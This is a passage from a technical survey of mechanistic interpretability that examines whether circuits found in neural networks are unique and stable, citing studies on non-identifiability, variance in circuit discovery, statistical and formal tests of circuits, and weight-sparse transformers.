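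All four tests compare outputs, but different computations can produce the same output. Applying the audit that Grant and colleagues suggest to the neurons inside the pathway catches the pair a and v, because v has switched on. In the modified example, this audit accepts b alone, which the test for missing parts wrongly rejects. The audit would need some tolerance in a language model because replacing anything tends to change later activations slightly. It also can't reveal b's role in keeping v off.

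## Whether the pathway found is the only one

More than one pathway can pass every test a researcher sets. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the data and assumptions together allow only one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria.

The running example, where v = ReLU(a − 2b) and y = u + v, fails this condition because the pairs (a, u) and (a, v) both give y = 1 at x = 1. Testing more inputs doesn't separate them, because v equals a when b is set to zero, so both pairs output ReLU(x) for every x, as the full network does. We can distinguish them only by looking at the activations inside the full network, where v is always zero.

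How much two circuits share matters, because two that differ by one idle edge are hardly competing explanations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper on language models, calls non-uniqueness *strong* when two circuits both preserve the model's performance but have few edges in common, as measured by Jaccard similarity. The two pairs in the example share only one edge of five, the edge from x to a.

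### Counting every explanation in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative circuits by testing every circuit in a small network. They trained the network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. They then ran each circuit alone, with everything else removed, and found 85 "perfect" circuits that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

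A circuit shows only where the computation happens. To describe what it computes, Méloux and colleagues assigned each neuron a logic gate that fits its activations, but several gates can often fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and about 45,500 in total.

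They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that correspond to its variables. To test a match, they used an *interchange intervention*, which gives one variable in the algorithm the value it has on another input, does the same to the matching neurons, and compares the outputs. With only two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of matching variables to neurons passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

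As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

In a less artificial case, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and examined its last few layers, which were narrow enough to search. These layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these circuits to the untouched earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least that many.

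The counts overstate the number of genuine alternatives. In the running example, four of the 16 possible sets of neurons give y = 1 at x = 1, but only two of those are minimal. The other two add unneeded neurons to a and u. The search also removes neurons by deleting them, so it accepts circuits like a and v, which work only because the deletion switched on an inactive neuron. Some of the 85 circuits would probably fail a check of which neurons switched on. Even so, padding is very unlikely to account for all but one of the 45,500 explanations.

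Méloux and colleagues don't conclude that the search for mechanisms is hopeless. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control the network, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics. If the purpose is to learn how this network works, they think the present criteria are too weak. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this, because needing one more neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. They accept that language models may behave differently from toy networks, but say that someone would have to show why the problem goes away.

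### How much discovered circuits vary

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. Researchers instead repeat a search with something changed and see whether the same circuit comes back. (The pathways that different pruning methods find in image classifiers often do not.)

Low overlap between the circuits found may mean that the model contains several circuits that do equally well, or that there is one best circuit that a noisy method keeps missing. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish between these possibilities and claim only to measure the instability. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, and averaged their results over models and tasks.

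| What changed between searches | Jaccard similarity of the circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts, redrawn at random with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same general kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of 0.56 share 72% of their edges. Redrawing the same prompts lowers similarity more than paraphrasing them, which seems odd, but the rows aren't strictly comparable because the researchers didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

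Changes in the settings had a larger effect. On the indirect-object task, two variants of the method found circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama with a similarity of only 0.071. The circuits had nine and six edges, so they shared one edge. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on about 69% of prompts. These results are a serious criticism of the method at those settings, but they are weak evidence for rival mechanisms, because neither circuit reproduces the model's behavior.

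Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. The fast gradient estimate varied by more than its average, so the approximation adds a lot of noise.

Better scoring can remove some of this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaces the integrated-gradients score with conductance, computed for edges instead of neurons. The usual score multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient, whereas conductance multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and adds the results. Suppose an edge's value goes from 0 to 9 in the first step and from 9 to 10 in the second, and the gradients are 0 and 5. The output rises by 5, and conductance gives 9 × 0 + 1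 × 5 = 5, while the usual score is 10 × 2.5 = 25. Wu and colleagues ran both methods on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, using GPT-2 and Pythia models. The circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with the usual score, and often more, and were similarly faithful.

Circuits found with conductance still depended on the prompt's wording. When each prompt was given its own circuit, GPT-2 small's circuits for verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. This looks inconsistent with the 0.80 for paraphrases in the table. A likely reason is that the circuits in the table came from scores averaged over many prompts, and an average can stay the same even when individual prompts take different routes.

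If each template has its own route, a single circuit for "verb agreement" may not exist. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. In one case, a circuit made plural verbs more likely in one sentence, but when they patched it into another, the model favoured singular verbs. This objection does not apply to a critical pathway for a single input.

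Repeated searches sometimes find largely the same circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search for the circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things with three random seeds and different sets of prompts, and the overlap was generally between 0.8 and 1. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, but they would average the overlap over at least 100 redrawn datasets, far more than the three seeds used here.

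When repeated searches give different circuits, the most faithful one may not be the best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method with 30 seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. In some pairs, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts. For one method, with zeros as replacements, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points in those pairs. Because the average covers only those pairs, it doesn't show how often faithfulness picks the worse circuit.

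### Treating a circuit as a hypothesis

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed three strict statistical tests based on how likely a result would be if the circuit were nothing special.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. A circuit passes if the data are compatible with its winning on 40% to 60% of prompts.
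- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, the score of what remains should give no information about the full model's score on the same prompt.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its edges, many times over. A real edge should do more damage than 90% of these.

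They applied the tests to six known circuits. Two came from tiny transformers that run known programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program: proportion of "x" | passes | passes | passes |
| Known program: reversing a sequence | passes | passes | passes |
| Induction, small transformer | fails | passes | passes |
| Completing Python documentation, small transformer | fails | fails | passes |
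| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | fails | fails | fails |
| "Greater than", GPT-2 small | fails | fails | fails |

Both circuits from a real language model failed every test. They contained many unnecessary edges, since the researchers could remove about half the edges in the "greater than" circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.001 below the model would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test only means that the data didn't rule the claim out, and passing is easier with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

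The tests show whether a circuit meets a standard, but not whether another circuit also meets it. In the running example, both pairs would pass the equivalence test on any set of inputs.

### Random pathways and untrained networks

Comparing a circuit with random ones is a less strict test. Shi and colleagues built random circuits out of complete paths from input to output, so that each one could carry a signal. The two GPT-2 circuits fail the strict tests, but they were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are not arbitrary.

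Removal gave a less clear result. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But when the removed values were replaced with values from altered prompts, removing the GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This is a weak test, because a small random set of edges seldom forms a complete route from input to output.

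A single random draw can also mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads as a control and repeated this with eight more seeds. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point of each other. In Pythia 1B, the large effect seen in a single draw depended mostly on the seed. The paper recommends using at least five seeds when a control gives a large or surprising result.

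Comparing a circuit with one for a different task is a stricter test than comparing it with a random circuit. In the Gemma-2 models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for any two tasks had a similarity of 0.62 to 1. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. A researcher could find the same circuit in every search and still learn almost nothing about either task. When the units were single neurons, the similarity was at most 0.19, except between two closely related sets of science questions.

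An untrained network, whose weights are still random, provides another control. It hasn't learned grammar, so a method for finding mechanisms should find no circuit for verb agreement in it, or at least none that beats random circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several kinds of method, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparent activity related to social emotions.

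A method may be working correctly when it finds a pathway in an untrained network. Random weights still turn inputs into outputs, and some paths contribute more to the output than others, so the method can correctly identify the strongest ones. But it is wrong to describe those paths as a mechanism for a task the network can't do. It helps to compare the trained network's pathway with the one the same method finds before training, to see whether the trained one is smaller, more faithful or more consistent.

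### Reporting what the explanations share

Researchers can respond to competing circuits by publishing all of them and reporting how often each part appears. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating the circuits from repeated searches as a distribution, as statisticians do with uncertain estimates. An edge that appears in 95 of 100 circuits then deserves more trust than one that appears in 40.

This takes about 100 searches instead of one, which is practical with gradient methods but not with methods that test every edge. A larger drawback is that the common part may not work alone. The two pairs in the running example share only a, and a by itself gives y = 0. If a network has two interchangeable routes, each route needs the parts it doesn't share with the other, so a report should also list which parts can substitute for each other.

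Differences between the circuits found may not matter for practical purposes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits in Gemma-2-2B and uses them to reduce toxic text and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Circuits found from two different samples of prompts had an edge similarity of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. But the adjustments computed from them pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97), and the effect on behaviour hardly changed. The paper explains that each adjustment is an average over many features, so it barely depends on which edges the circuit includes. However, because the adjustments work equally well with different circuits, their success is no evidence for any one circuit.

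### Matching a stated algorithm

A stricter test requires the explanation to name an algorithm and the network to respond to interchange interventions as that algorithm predicts. In the running example, this test rejects a and v. The explanation "v carries x to the output" predicts that giving v its value from x = 3 will raise y to 3. But v is also 0 at x = 3 in the full network, so y stays at 1. Giving u its value from x = 3 raises y to 3, as the explanation through u predicts.

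The interventions separate the two pairs because they take place in the full network, with b still active. But the exclusive-or network had 159 matches, so the demand doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Someone also has to propose the algorithm. There are 56 formulas for exclusive-or of the depth that Méloux and colleagues allowed, and nobody has a systematic way to choose candidates for a task such as continuing a story. Méloux and colleagues would like a stronger version, in which the algorithm accounts for every state of the network and every omitted part has a causal justification. That would remove many of the rivals, but it would also remove much of the simplicity that makes a circuit useful.

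### Guarantees over a region of inputs

The usual tests try a finite number of inputs and replacement values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves statements about a network for every input in a continuous region. They define two guarantees. An *input-robust* circuit C stays within a tolerance δ of the full network G for every input z in the region Z, with the other activations fixed at chosen values:

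‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

A *patching-robust* circuit stays within δ on a given input when the other parts are set to any values that some input in the region produces.

To prove either, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, then have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs.

Of these guarantees, only patching robustness distinguishes the two pairs in the running example. Both pairs are input-robust with δ = 0 on any region, because they compute the same function as the full network when the other neurons are zero. In the patching case, the pathway receives x = 1 while the other neurons take their values from any input between 0.5 and 1.5. If the pathway is a and u, the others are b and v, and y stays at 1 because v is always 0. If the pathway is a and v, v is still 0 with the replaced b, but the replaced u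 is between 0.5 and 1.5, so y can be wrong by up to 0.5.

The researchers also show that "minimal" has several meanings, using an example where the output is the exclusive-or (⊕) of six parts. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, so the output is x₂. The first three parts together also give x₂, and removing any one of them changes the result, but removing the second and third together does not. If we require that no combination of parts can be removed without changing the result, five circuits remain: the first part alone, and four pairs that each combine an x₁ with an x₁ ⊕ x₂. Choosing the smallest leaves only the first part, but that answer is unique by definition and doesn't show that the network relies on the first part more than on the others.

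Finding a circuit from which no single part can be removed may take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of parts, or up to about a million for 1,000 parts. Each check requires a proof about the network. A faster search needs only about ten checks, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one part it can't do without. Hadad and colleagues tested standard image networks from the verification literature, which are far simpler than current language models. Their circuits were proven robust, while even tiny changes broke circuits found by sampling.

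*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit won't change if someone edits a limited number of examples in the dataset. It uses *randomized smoothing*, which runs a method on many randomly altered versions of its input and keeps the answers that come up reliably. This works with any discovery method and addresses the instability directly. But it doesn't show that the circuit is correct, since a method that always returned a and v would also be certified.

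### Networks trained to have small pathways

All these remedies start from a trained network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained networks to be easier to interpret. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and there are few alternative routes.

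The OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task well with everything else held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

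The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit uses nine of the main components' connections to the rest of the model. There are only 41 in total, so a person can check the others.

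Like the pruning methods for image classifiers, this search optimises a mask, so a small circuit that does the task isn't necessarily the one the model uses. Gao and colleagues have better evidence for their bracket-counting circuit. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that didn't average over the text would give no reason to expect them.

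The main drawback is that the explanation applies to a new and much less efficient model. Gao and colleagues say sparse models are unlikely to ever match the most capable models, and they had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have preliminary results with *bridges*, which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

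Sparse training doesn't seem to leave just one circuit per task. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with different templates still used different circuits in Gao and colleagues' models. The overlap between templates increased as the weights became sparser, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks, which became comparable to the overlap between templates on the quotation-mark task. The models may therefore simply have been reusing the same few neurons for more purposes.
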